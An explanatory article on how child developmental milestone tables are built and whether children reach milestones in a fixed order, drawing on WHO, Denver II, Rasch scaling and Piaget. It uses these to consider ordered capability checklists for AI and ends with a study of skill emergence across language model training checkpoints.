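# Child milestone checklists as a model for ordered AI capability checklists

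## How a child milestone table is made, and the idea of making one for AI

A child milestone table lists skills that young children acquire, such as sitting up, waving goodbye or combining two words, and gives the ages at which certain percentages of children can do each one. Parents and health workers use these tables to notice a child who may be developing late. A similar table for artificial intelligence (AI) could be useful if AI systems gained their abilities in a regular order. An evaluator could then find a new system's place in the table, infer much of what it can already do, and get some warning of what comes next. Whether that could work depends on where the numbers in the child tables come from.

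A *milestone* is a skill, such as walking alone, that an observer records as reached or not reached. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *WHO Motor Development Study* (WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study Group, 2006) followed 816 healthy children in five countries. It estimated that 25% of them first walked alone by 333 days, 50% by 365, 75% by 400, 90% by 438 and 99% by 534. Each of these figures is a *percentile age*, the age by which a given percentage of children have reached a milestone.

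Suppose a girl is 13 months old and isn't walking yet. Roughly a quarter of the healthy children in the study weren't walking at that age either, so her parents have little reason to worry. If she still isn't walking at 18 months, she is later than 99% of them, and a doctor should examine her.

The WHO group uses the term *window of achievement* for the span between the 1st and 99th percentile ages. These are the estimates for all six of its milestones, in months:

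| Milestone | 1st | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting without support | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Standing with assistance | 4.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Hands-and-knees crawling | 5.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Walking with assistance | 5.9 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Standing alone | 6.9 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 16.9 |
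| Walking alone | 8.2 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 17.6 |

The windows overlap a great deal. The slowest children sat up without support at around nine months, when the fastest were already walking. The group drew no lines inside the published windows because it regards all variation within them as normal. It provides the inner percentiles for researchers.

### Norms, standards and screening

Milestone tables combine two kinds of judgement. *Criterion-referenced* judgement compares a performance with a fixed description of the task, while *norm-referenced* judgement compares it with how a defined population performs. Whether a child walks alone is a criterion-referenced question. The WHO fieldworkers required at least five independent steps, upright and with a straight back, without touching a person or object, regardless of what other children could do. Whether the child walks *late* is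 a norm-referenced question, because the answer depends on when other children learn to walk.

Norms are useful because criteria for different skills have no common unit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about measuring AI. A tester can score short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers someone remembers, and can grade metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) in levels, but can't convert one score into the other. For children, age provides a common scale. A pediatrician can't directly compare taking five steps with saying a two-word sentence, but can find out what share of children do each by a given birthday. The result then depends on who else took the test. The glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such measures "populational".

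The population used to set a norm also matters. A *reference* describes how some population does develop, whereas a *standard* sets out how children should develop. WHO's *Child growth standards* (2025) gives the history behind the distinction. From the 1970s, WHO used growth charts that recorded how children in a single country grew at that time. In 2006 it introduced new charts for children under five, based on children who grew up with few constraints on their growth. Their mothers breastfed them and did not smoke, and they had little exposure to poor diet or infection. The change of charts alone increased the number of children counted as stunted (too short for their age).

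The motor windows come from the same project and are also a standard. The 534-day figure is therefore the age by which 99% of healthy children in favourable conditions walk, not 99% of all the world's children, so the WHO group argues that a child anywhere who walks later deserves attention. It adds that people often misuse references as standards, treating children as abnormal because they differ from the particular children who were measured.

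A child who deserves attention does not necessarily have a disorder. *Screening* is a quick check that picks out children for a closer look, and *diagnosis* is the closer look. Their results can differ widely, as the history of Denver II shows. Denver II is a screening test of 125 tasks for children from birth to six, which Frankenburg, Dodds and Archer published in 1992 as a revision of an American test from 1967. *Psychometric profile of the Ages and Stages Questionnaires, Japanese translation* (Mezawa, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes the Denver II scoring rule. A child gets a "delay" for failing a task that 90% of children of the same age can do, and a "caution" for failing one that between 75% and 90% can do. One delay or two cautions count as a positive screen.

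*Accuracy of the Denver-II in developmental screening* (1992) tested that rule on 104 children from five day-care centres. One examiner gave each child individual tests of intelligence, language, achievement and adaptive behaviour, and a second examiner, who did not know those results, gave Denver II. The full battery found developmental problems in 17% of the children. Denver II flagged 83% of these children but correctly passed only 43% of those developing normally. That means it flagged about 15 of the 18 children with a problem and about 49 of the 86 without one, so roughly three out of four flagged children had no problem that the longer tests could find. Counting "questionable" and "untestable" results as normal raised the share of normally developing children who passed to 80%, but lowered the share of children with problems who were flagged to 56%.

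### From home visits to a percentile age

The WHO researchers chose their six skills because they considered them universal, fundamental to walking upright and simple to test. They then wrote a definition for each skill. The definition of walking alone excludes a child's first three or four uncertain steps into a parent's outstretched hands, which most families would call walking. If the researchers had counted those steps, the ages in the bottom row of the table would all be lower.

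Trained fieldworkers in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States then visited each child at home every month from 4 to 12 months of age, and every two months after that until the child had reached all six milestones or turned two. They tested all six skills at each visit and assumed no order among them. A child could pass, fail, refuse, or be too drowsy, upset or ill to test. Caretakers, mostly mothers, kept their own record of the dates when the child reached each milestone.

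Fieldworkers were present on the day a child first walked only by luck, so their visits give an interval rather than an exact date. A child who fails at 11 months and passes at 12 first walked between those visits. If $T$ is the age at first success, $L$ the age at the last visit without it and $R$ the age at the first visit with it, then $L < T \le R$.

For walking alone, the group could define such an interval for 794 children. The other 22 had not met the criteria when the study stopped observing them at 24 months, so $T$ is known only to be greater than 24 months. These cases, which statisticians call right-censored, have to stay in the analysis because dropping the slowest children would make the population look quicker than it is. For crawling, the group left out 35 children who never crawled on hands and knees, so the crawling percentiles apply only to children who crawl that way.

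Refusals widen the intervals. If a child would not cooperate at 11 months, the last informative visit was at 10 months, so the interval grew from one month to two. In these cases the researchers looked at the caretaker's date, provided the caretaker had tested the child rather than relying on memory. They used it only to choose the more likely lower end of the interval, because they expected proud parents to report early.

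The next step is to turn the 816 intervals into a curve. Let $F(t)$ be the share of children who have reached the milestone by age $t$. One method picks the curve that makes the observed intervals most probable. Each child with an interval contributes the probability $F(R) - F(L)$, and each right-censored child contributes $1 - F(24\text{ months})$. The WHO researchers tried methods that use the intervals like this. They also tried using the midpoint of each child's interval as the date, but this bunched the dates at mid-month and made the curve rise in steps. In the end they drew one random date from within each child's interval. The estimates were similar to those from the interval methods, and every child with an interval had a usable date.

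The curves themselves come from failure-time models, the same mathematics that engineers apply to the life of machine parts, except that here the "failure" is a first success. These models work with the hazard, which is the rate at which children who do not walk yet start walking at age $t$:

$$h(t) = \frac{F'(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

If the hazard were constant, a six-month-old would be as likely to start walking tomorrow as a 13-month-old who does not walk yet. That is plainly false, so the useful models let the hazard change with age. The group compared five candidate shapes for each milestone. For walking alone the best fit was a flexible curve called the generalized gamma, but the 22 right-censored children pulled it about so much that the highest percentiles became very uncertain. The researchers took the runner-up, the log-logistic curve, which fitted almost as well:

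$$F(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/a)^{-b}}$$

Here $a$ is the median age, and a larger $b$ means that children bunch more tightly around it. To get a percentile age, set $F(t)$ equal to the share $p$ and solve for the age:

$$t_p = a\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/b}$$

The published percentiles for walking alone imply a $b$ of about 12. With $a = 365$ days and $b = 12$, the formula gives 333 days for the 25th percentile, 400 for the 75th, 438 for the 90th and 535 for the 99th, all within a day of the published figures. The whole row can therefore be reproduced from two numbers about the children, $a$ and $b$, and an assumption about the shape of the curve.

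That assumption matters most at the far end of the curve, which is also where decisions are made. The median age for walking alone has a 95% confidence interval of 362 to 369 days, while the interval for the 99th percentile is 521 to 547 days. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the shape of the curve is right. The fitted curve has 99% of children walking by 17.6 months, but fieldworkers had not seen 22 of the 816 children (2.7%) walk by 24 months. A companion paper in the *WHO Child Growth Standards* (2006) supplement reports that, according to their caretakers, 55% of these 22 children did walk alone by then. That leaves about ten children, or 1.2% of the sample, not walking at 24 months, whereas the curve has only 1% not walking at 17.6 months. The 99th percentile age for walking is therefore probably somewhat too low, and it depends a good deal on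 the choice of curve.

The finished table also cannot give a percentile for an individual child. A single visit is enough to find a child's percentile for height, but not for walking, because the walking curve describes the age at which children first walk, and one visit does not reveal that age. Two children who are not yet walking are recorded the same way, though one may start tomorrow and the other in three months. Two children who already walk are also recorded the same way. The WHO group therefore recommends asking only which milestones a child of this age should have reached by now. Before nine months the answer is none, because no window has closed yet.

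### Norms from children seen only once

Following hundreds of families for most of two years is expensive, so most milestone scales use a *cross-sectional* design. Examiners test many children of different ages once each and calculate the share who pass at each age. If children never lose a skill, the share who can walk at 400 days equals the share who first walked by 400 days, so this design estimates the same $F(t)$ as following children over time. That assumption is safe for walking in healthy infants, though a child may stop using a skill for a while after an illness.

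To set the norms for Denver II, Frankenburg and colleagues tried out 336 candidate tasks on more than 2,000 children, giving each task 540 times on average. They then used regression to relate passing to age. On the printed chart, each task is a horizontal bar marked at the ages by which 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of children pass. The examiner draws a vertical line at the child's age and starts with tasks whose bars lie entirely to the left of the line.

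The skills in the chart follow one another in even steps, partly because the developers chose tasks that fit that pattern. When they cut 336 tasks to 125, their criteria included a "smooth step-like progression" in the 90% ages, ease of scoring, and small differences between subgroups. The chart is therefore not good evidence that development itself comes in even steps.

Abessa, Worku and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation and standardization of a Western tool for assessing child development*, repeated the exercise in Jimma, in south-western Ethiopia, and their method shows the cross-sectional calculation in its simplest form. They tested healthy children from a few days old to almost six years and based the norms on 1,597 of them. For each task they fitted a logistic curve, in which the chance of passing depends on age alone:

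$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{age}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \cdot \text{age})}}$$

Solving for age gives $\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \alpha\right)/\beta$, the age at which a share $p$ of children pass. Setting $p = 0.9$ gives the 90% age. Where the logistic curve fitted badly, they used a more flexible one.

They also had to change 36 of the tasks. For example, they replaced raisins with coffee beans, and preparing a bowl of cereal with serving oneself injera, the local flatbread. Even after these changes, the 90% ages differed significantly from the American ones on 42 tasks, about a third of the test. A child in Jimma could therefore be late by the American ages but on time compared with other local children. The researchers concluded that each population needs its own norms. The WHO group, which studied six motor skills in children from well-off homes, had found the differences between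 countries small enough to pool all the children. Both conclusions can be right, since playing pat-a-cake and holding a pencil depend far more than standing up does on what local adults do with children.

The largest scale of this type comes from Israel, where nurses at public clinics check nearly every young child at set ages. Sudry, Zimmerman and colleagues analysed 3,774,517 evaluations of 643,958 children, covering 59 milestones (*Standardization of a Developmental Milestone Scale Using Data From Children in Israel*, 2022). To describe a low-risk population, they had already excluded about 196,000 children, most of whom were born early, had low birth weight, or had unusual weight or head measurements.

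The same child often appears in these records several times, but the researchers kept only the first evaluation of each milestone. A nurse has little reason to retest crawling once a child has passed, but a child who fails is tested again, so pooling all the tests would have overrepresented slow crawlers at later ages. The researchers grouped the children by age in weeks (in months from age two), computed the share who passed in each group, and smoothed the results by averaging over neighbouring groups. They then found the ages at which the share first went above 75%, 90% and 95%. They had enough children that they did not need to assume a shape for the curve relating pass rate to age.

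Numbers that large still do not make up for a gap in the testing schedule. For 18 of the 59 milestones, more than 95% of children already passed at the earliest age tested, so the true age at which 95% pass is lower by an unknown amount. For another three, the share of children passing never rose above 95%. In 8.7% of all passes, nurses accepted a parent's word because they could not see the skill themselves, mostly for talking and daily tasks such as getting dressed.

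Of the 27 milestones that Sudry and colleagues could match with Denver II, 18 had similar ages and the other nine came earlier in Israel. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to differences in the children or in the testing. The age at which children walk alone varies less between studies. According to the *WHO Motor Development Study*, the median in five older scales ranges from 11.7 to 14 months. The 14-month figure comes from a small British study from the early 1950s, and the other four are within a month of WHO's own median of 12.0 months.

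### The same table for AI

To build such a table for AI, someone would first write a *capability ladder*, a list of abilities in the order they are expected to appear. They would then test many systems on every ability and publish the point by which a given share of systems can do each one. The idea that machines might develop along a childlike path is older. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) lays out a trajectory from perceiving and handling objects, through imitation and play, to communication and language. That trajectory is a plan for builders to follow, whereas a milestone table must report what systems actually did, including any that skipped a step.

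An AI table would need an order, an age scale, a population, a pass rule and a cut-off. Child researchers can establish some of these with little effort. Every child has an age, which starts at birth and advances at the same rate for everybody. A language model's age could be measured in training steps, computing power used in training, or months since some earlier model came out, and these measures will not always put two models in the same order.

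Choosing a reference population is even harder for AI. WHO could measure 816 children around the year 2000 and expect babies born decades later to resemble them. Romero and colleagues describe a population of AI models as a "very volatile" reference point because the field moves so fast. A model that was ahead of 90% of its peers one year may be behind most of them the next without having changed. Romero and colleagues propose using people as the norm instead, and grading each task by the share of the world's population that could do it. This norm is steadier, but it ranks tasks by how hard they are for humans rather than for AI.

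A child passes the walking milestone by taking five steps. For an AI system, an evaluator must decide how many attempts to allow, how many must succeed, and what tools or hints the system may use. Different choices can place the same system higher or lower on the checklist. WHO sets its cut-off at the age when 99% of healthy children have succeeded, while Denver II uses 90%. Both cut-offs are meant to identify children who are late. With AI, the concern is often that a system will reach a dangerous ability early, so a cut-off for that purpose would be set at a low percentage.

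Sorting the skills in a percentile table by median age puts them in an order, but individual children may not learn them in that order. For example, in one family the first child might learn skill A at 8 months and skill B at 9, and the second might learn A at 10 months and B at 11. In another family, the first child might learn A at 8 months and B at 11, and the second might learn B at 9 months and A at 10. Both families produce the same percentile table, because the ages are 8 and 10 months for A and 9 and 11 months for B. But the second child in the second family learned B before A. Detecting this requires following the same child across both skills, as the WHO fieldworkers did when they found that about 90% of children shared a common sequence for five of the six milestones.

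Denver II scoring relies on the tasks being in order. When a child passes three tasks in a row, the examiner credits every task further left on the form without testing it. Abessa and colleagues list these as "implied passes". The time this saves is much of the appeal of an ordered checklist for AI, where thorough evaluation is slow and expensive. But the shortcut is sound only if the order holds within each individual.

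The timing in a milestone table can be wrong even when the order is right. If all children started walking and talking two months later than they do now, every age in the table would be wrong, but the sequence would still be correct. An AI checklist could likewise list capabilities in the right order but fail to predict when they will appear, because the next ones arrive in months when the last ones took years. Or the timing could be accurate, with half of all new models passing each test in the predicted year, while individual models pass the tests in different orders. An evaluator who saw a model pass the later test would then still have to give it the earlier one.

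## Whether children reach milestones in one order

The WHO fieldworkers' records show the sequence in which individual children acquired the six motor skills. The researchers counted these sequences in *WHO Child Growth Standards*:

| Order in which children reached the milestones | Children | Share of 816 |
|---|---|---|
| Sit, crawl, stand with help, walk with help, stand alone, walk alone | 340 | 41.7% |
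| Sit, stand with help, crawl, walk with help, stand alone, walk alone | 295 | 36.1% |
| Sit, stand with help, walk with help, crawl, stand alone, walk alone | 69 | 8.5% |
| Other orders | 77 | 9.4% |
| Never crawled on hands and knees | 35 | 4.3% |

No single order covers even half of the children. Without crawling, though, the top three rows show the same order: sit, stand with help, walk with help, stand alone, walk alone. Those rows contain 704 children, 86% of the whole sample and 90% of the 781 who crawled. The second percentage is the source of the "about 90%" in the *WHO Motor Development Study*, which is easy to misread. *Intra-Individual Variability in Gross Motor Development in Healthy Full-Term Infants* (Tupsila, Siritaratiwat and colleagues, 2022) cites it for a six-step sequence that begins with crawling.

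Of the 704 children, 340 crawled before they stood with help and 364 stood with help first. The percentile table doesn't show this variation. Sorting the six skills by median age gives the order in the second row, which only 36% of the children followed.

A *partial order*, in which only some pairs of skills have a fixed sequence, would be a more accurate description. Here, crawling comes after sitting and before standing alone, but has no fixed place relative to standing with help or walking with help. Some of the 77 children with other orders don't fit even this partial order.

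The fieldworker's visits also can't show which milestone came first when a child reaches both between one visit and the next. For example, a child might be unable to stand alone or walk alone at 12 months but able to do both at 14.

### How many children could reverse the order

The WHO children first stood alone at an average of 334 days (standard deviation 57) and first walked alone at an average of 368 days (standard deviation 54), so standing came 34 days earlier on average. The number of children who walked alone before they stood alone depends on how closely the two ages are correlated.

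Suppose both ages follow a normal distribution, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The gap between a child's two ages then has a mean of 34 days and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{57^2 + 54^2 - 2\rho \cdot 57 \cdot 54}$$

If the two ages are independent, $\rho = 0$ and $\sigma$ is about 79 days. The gap is then negative for 33% of children, who walk before they stand. If $\rho = 0.9$, $\sigma$ is 25 days and only 9% of children reverse the order. The percentile ages are the same in both cases.

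The WHO counts show that the milestones are not independent. Any crawler who walked alone before standing alone must be among the 77 children with other orders, so at most 10% of crawlers did so. This fits older research by Robson, cited in *Crawl Position Depends on Specific Earlier Motor Skills*, in which the ages at sitting, crawling and standing helped to predict the age at walking.

A classic set of records shows, on a small scale, that every child can reach milestones in the same order even when the age ranges for those milestones overlap. The psychologist Shirley visited babies at home every week or two, greased the soles of their feet with olive oil and measured the footprints they left on paper. Her dates for 21 babies appear in *Child development with the D-score*, a guide to measuring development by van Buuren, Eekhout and colleagues (2022). Twenty of the babies have dates for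 both walking with help and walking alone, and the two ages correlate at about 0.8. A boy called Torey did not walk with help until 72 weeks, when 18 of the others were already walking alone. Like every other baby in the table, he still walked with help before he walked alone.

### Testing an order with passes and fails

In a *Guttman scale*, anyone who passes one item also passes every easier item. If a set of skills forms such a scale, the number of passes is enough to tell you which skills a child has. Here are four of Shirley's babies at 40 weeks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

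| Baby | Steps when held up | Stands | Walks with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Peter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Larry, Peter and Carol fit the scale. Max doesn't, because he went straight from stepping to walking with help and has no date for standing. The usual summary of how well a table like this fits is the *coefficient of reproducibility*:

$$\text{reproducibility} = 1 - \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{responses}}$$

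Changing one of Max's entries would make his row fit, so the table has one error in 12 responses and a coefficient of 0.92. Another way of counting errors compares his row with the one expected on a perfect scale. Max has two passes, which on a perfect scale would be stepping and standing, so two of his entries count as errors and the coefficient is 0.83. The customary minimum is 0.90, so the results for these four babies form a Guttman scale by the first count but not the second.

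Including skills that nearly all children pass or nearly all fail can also inflate the coefficient. None of the four babies walked alone at 40 weeks, so adding that skill raises the first figure from 0.92 to 0.94 without adding evidence that the order is right. If 95% of children pass one skill and 5% pass another, unrelated skill, only 5% of 5% of the children, or one in 400, would pass the hard skill and fail the easy one. The coefficient would be above 0.99. If half of children passed each of the two unrelated skills, it would be 0.875.

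*Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny and Rubin, 1977) proposed ways to estimate how high the coefficient of reproducibility would be by chance. According to *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003), Guttman's original technique had a poor criterion of fit and disappeared from standard statistical packages. Its successors compare the number of reversals with the number expected if the items were unrelated.

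A reversal occurs when a child passes a later milestone but fails an earlier one. If the children tested differ widely in age, finding fewer reversals than unrelated items would produce isn't enough to show that children reach milestones in one order. Newborns fail nearly everything on a milestone list and two-year-olds pass most of it, so a mixed group will show far fewer reversals whatever the reason for the order. A convincing test requires children of similar ages, or the same children followed over time.

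The Guttman scale also has no room for luck, and a baby who can stand may refuse to do so on the day of the visit. The *Rasch model* replaces the strict rule with a probability. If child $n$ has ability $\beta_n$ and skill $i$ has difficulty $\delta_i$, the chance of a pass is

$$P_{ni} = \frac{e^{\beta_n - \delta_i}}{1 + e^{\beta_n - \delta_i}}$$

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in units called logits. A child whose ability equals the difficulty of a skill has a 50% chance of passing, and a child whose ability is 1.1 logits higher has a 75% chance. Van Schuur explains that multiplying the difference between ability and difficulty, $\beta_n - \delta_i$, by an ever larger constant makes the curve of passing probability against ability steeper until it becomes a step, and the model becomes a Guttman scale.

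The formula also gives the expected number of reversals. Take two skills whose difficulties are $g$ logits apart, and consider only the children who pass exactly one of them. The share who pass the harder one is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}$$

whatever the children's ability. With a gap of one logit this is 27%, and with a gap of three it is 5%. An order in the Rasch sense is therefore a matter of degree, and two neighbouring skills may hardly be ordered at all.

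Van Buuren and colleagues fitted the model to data on 57 milestones from 2,151 Dutch children, whom health workers assessed up to nine times before the age of two. The model fitted very well. One of their checks gives a high value when a child fails easy items and passes hard ones, and this value exceeded the usual limit in 446 of 16,538 assessments (2.7%).

This result supports a common direction of development more than a strict sequence. On the Dutch scale, crawling with the belly off the floor and walking while holding on to furniture have the same difficulty, so children who can do only one of them should be split evenly between the two. Using two words with comprehension is four points harder. Based on the pass rates in the chapter, that gap is about two logits, so among children who can either crawl this way or use two words, but not both, roughly 13% would be able to use two words.

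There are two further reasons for caution. Van Buuren and colleagues prefer to discard items that do not fit the model rather than loosen it, which favours orderly scales. The health workers also stopped testing a milestone once a child had passed it, so the data would not show whether a child later lost the skill.

A skill's difficulty can also differ between groups of children. Among Dutch children at the same overall level of development, taking off shoes and socks was 0.86 logits easier for girls, and crawling on the belly was 0.84 logits easier for boys. These two skills normally appear many months apart, so their order stays the same. But shifts of that size could put two skills of similar difficulty in a different order for girls than for boys.

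### Why one skill comes before another

Some skills include others. A child who walks alone is holding herself up on her own legs, so she can stand, at least in that sense. Van Buuren and colleagues point out that a child who walks but can't stand is impossible, and suggest that such a pair could be merged into one item with three levels. Records may still contain apparent exceptions. Max and his fellow subject Martin both have a date for walking with help but none for standing. A baby may pass through a stage between two visits, or may never show it in the form the examiner looks for. The records are guaranteed to show the order only if the pass rule for the later skill includes everything in the rule for the earlier one.

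Other skills help a child reach a later milestone without being necessary for it. *An update of the development of motor behavior* (Franchak and Adolph, 2024) reviews research in which babies who had first crawled on their bellies or pivoted in circles were twice as proficient when they began to crawl on hands and knees as babies who hadn't. Yet many infants never crawl on their bellies. Sitting similarly helps babies handle objects. A baby who sits without support has both hands free to turn a toy over and finger it, while a baby lying on his front needs one arm to prop himself up. But babies on their backs and fronts also reach for things, though less well.

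Finally, two skills may simply tend to appear at different ages. Most children walk before they combine two words, but walking is not part of talking, and a child who can't walk may still learn to talk well.

These differences matter for the shortcut in Denver II, where an examiner gives a child credit for easier tasks without testing them. The examiner can safely assume that a child who walks can stand. Assuming that a child who crawls on hands and knees once crawled on her belly will often be wrong. Assuming that a child who talks can walk will usually be right, but not for a child with the kind of motor problem the screening is meant to find. An ordered checklist for AI would have the same weakness wherever its order was based only on when abilities usually appear.

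Skills in different areas of development are probably the least tightly ordered. *Coupling and Differentiation in Early Development* (2026), from the parenting-app company Kinedu, examined answers from the caregivers of 3.5 million children. Children who were ahead in one area, such as language, tended to be ahead in others, and this correlation rose with age from about 0.59 to 0.66. But when the same children were followed over time, the correlation between a child's progress in one area and progress in another fell from 0.49 in the first months to 0.27 at around one year, and stayed below its early level afterwards.

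So a toddler's recent gains in movement predict rather little about her recent gains in speech, even though children who walk early often talk early too. The data come from the company's own product and depend on parents' answers, and the analysis measured correlations, not how often children reached milestones in each order. But if areas advance at partly separate rates, the order of a motor skill and a language skill should vary more between children than the order of two motor skills.

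### How far the order depends on upbringing

The strongest claim that development is the same everywhere comes from INTERGROWTH-21st, an international project on growth before and after birth. The project's 2019 paper, *Neurodevelopmental milestones and associated behaviours are similar among healthy children* (Villar, Fernandes and colleagues), covers 1,307 children assessed at about two years of age in Brazil, India, Italy, Kenya and the UK. In 14 of 16 areas, differences between the five sites accounted for between 1.3% (cognition) and 9.2% (overall behaviour) of the variation between children. They accounted for about 14% in each of the other two areas, emotional reactivity and negative behaviour, which the researchers thought might reflect cultural differences in how people judge a child's conduct.

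Differences between sites accounted for 6.9% of the variation in the age at walking alone. If ages varied as much in this study as in WHO's, the standard deviation between sites was about two weeks. That is small compared with the 34 days between the average ages for standing alone and walking alone, so the two averages should come in the same order at most sites.

From these results, Villar and colleagues conclude that both the sequence and the timing of milestones are "likely innate and universal" when children are healthy and well fed. They have good evidence for similar timing but weak evidence about sequence. They assessed each child once, near the second birthday, and relied on caregivers to report the ages when the child had first stood and walked. Like a percentile table, a comparison of averages between countries doesn't show the order in which any one child learned skills.

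The families also had similar backgrounds. They lived in cities and used hospitals that served middle-class and richer patients, and the mothers had a median of 15 years of education. The researchers chose such families to see how children develop without poverty or illness, but this may also have excluded many of the differences in child-rearing that could change the order of milestones.

Those differences can be large. In some cultures, caregivers hold babies without supporting the head and trunk, and give them practice at sitting. Franchak and Adolph report that these babies sit independently before five months, earlier than three quarters of the WHO children, and so steadily that caregivers leave them on high furniture while doing chores in another room. Habits also change within a culture. Adolph and Hospodar report in *Motor Development* that after Western parents began putting babies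 to sleep on their backs to prevent sudden infant death, babies propped themselves up on their arms and rolled over later than before. They suggest that the babies were getting less practice on their fronts just before and after sleep.

Reaching one milestone earlier or later changes the order only if that milestone passes another. Sitting is normally the first of WHO's six milestones, so a culture that gets babies sitting earlier does not change the order. Crawling changes place much more easily. *Longitudinal associations between infant movement behaviours and development* reports that babies who spent more time on their fronts while awake reached all six WHO milestones earlier. The association was about four and a half times as strong for crawling as for sitting, and one and a half times as strong for crawling as for standing with help. More time on the floor might therefore lead a baby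 to crawl before standing with help, and the WHO children were almost evenly divided on which of those two came first. The associations for standing alone and walking alone were nearly equal, so their order should hardly change. The study was observational, and the associations may instead arise because stronger babies tolerate more time on their fronts.

Franchak and Adolph reject a universal sequence. They write that infants acquire skills in different orders, skip stages and return to earlier forms of movement. In some cultures and periods, many infants never crawled, or crawled only after they began to walk, and the CDC, the American public health agency, has removed crawling from its milestone checklist. They also argue that the skills on the traditional charts reflect the habits of the researchers and families who happened to take part in the early studies.

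The claim about crawling is right, and the WHO counts support it. The counts are harder to reconcile with the broader claim, since 704 of 781 crawlers in five countries reached the other five milestones in the same order. Much of the disagreement is about which skills to list. A chart of rolling, belly crawling, bottom-shuffling and hands-and-knees crawling would look disorderly, while a chart limited to increasingly difficult ways of being upright looks regular, partly because the later skills include the earlier ones.

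The conditions of a test can change the order too. Newborns make stepping movements when held upright on a hard surface. The steps usually disappear by two months and return at eight to ten months, so stepping seems to come both before and after sitting. But Franchak and Adolph describe experiments in which the missing steps returned at once when researchers held the babies on a moving treadmill or put their legs in water. The babies' legs had probably become too heavy for their muscles to lift. A five-month-old may therefore fail the test on the floor and pass it in water.

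Individual children also progress unevenly. Tupsila and colleagues tested 41 healthy Thai infants every month from 15 days to 13 months of age and compared each score with norms for Thai babies. On average, a child's highest and lowest percentiles were 66 points apart, so a typical child could be near the bottom of the group in one month and near the top in another. Two infants scored low enough at four months to be considered at risk of delay, but both were walking by 13 months.

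This is strong evidence against judging a child from a single visit, but it doesn't show that the order varies. If a child learns nothing new for six weeks and then three things in two weeks, her percentile will rise and fall even if she learns everything in the standard order. The test's scoring also couldn't have revealed a different order, because it assumes the standard one. Within each posture, the examiner gives credit for every item below the least mature one the child shows.

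### Piaget's stages

The best-known claim that thinking develops in a fixed order comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He divided childhood into four main periods and argued that every child goes through them in the same order, though at different speeds. He thought each period brought a new way of reasoning that the child could apply to many problems.

One of Piaget's tests uses two equal balls of clay. The examiner rolls one into a sausage and asks whether both pieces still contain the same amount of clay. Later, the examiner asks whether they still weigh the same, and whether they would push aside the same amount of water. All three answers seem to require the same insight, that changing the shape doesn't change the quantity. Yet children tend to answer correctly about amount first, then weight, then water. Piaget called this uneven timing *décalage*, French for a gap or time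 lag.

Décalage is hard to reconcile with a theory of general stages, which implies that a child's new way of reasoning should work for weight as soon as it works for amount. The clay is the same each time, so either the later questions must require something extra or the theory must contain a mistake. Children may pass the three questions in quite a regular order, but passing the first does not show that a child can pass the others, and a tester who assigned her to a stage based on one question would overestimate her.

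Critics in the 1970s also questioned what a fixed order would prove. Several of Piaget's criteria for a genuine stage led to the prediction that children in every culture would acquire certain abilities in the same sequence. The critics replied that in many of his sequences the later ability consisted of the earlier one plus something more. Such an order follows from how the tasks are defined, so it would appear in every culture whether or not children's minds went through stages.

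The same objection affects a test that Weisz and Zigler (1979) described, which compares children with and without intellectual disabilities. They reasoned that the same order of Piaget's stages in children with very different IQs would support his account, and that different orders would refute its claim of universality. Different orders would indeed count against Piaget, but where one task contains another, the two groups would show the same order even if he were wrong about how children think. The informative comparisons are between tasks that a child could in principle learn in either order, such as judging weight and judging amount, and they need a separate record of passes and fails for each child.

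## Whether skills appear in one order while a language model is trained

The order in which skills appear is easier to record in a language model than in a child. Recording it in a child takes months of home visits, and researchers can't go back and repeat a visit that went badly. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Developers can save a copy of the model, or *checkpoint*, at any time, and researchers can later give every checkpoint the same tests.

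### The Implicit Curriculum study

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, used checkpoints to test what they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. It holds that skills emerge in a stable order across models, and that combined skills come after their parts. They assembled 91 short tasks, of which 53 are simple and 38 are composites that chain simple operations together. Some of the simple ones come from a 1976 kit of cognitive tests for people. Here are a few examples:

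| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Verb to its -ing form | run | running |
| Country to capital | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Two-step arithmetic | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |
| Composite: -ing form, then capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Composite: English to French, then first letter | hello | b |
| Composite: Spanish to English, then reverse | hola | olleh |

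The models come from four open families: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. They range from 410 million to 13 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two of the LLM360 models, Crystal and Amber, make a useful comparison because they are the same size, but Crystal was trained largely on code and Amber largely on ordinary prose. For each model, the researchers used about 20 checkpoints, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. A task's *emergence time* is the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy exceeds a set threshold, 80% in the main analysis.

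To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and computed Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $d_i$ is the difference between task $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1.

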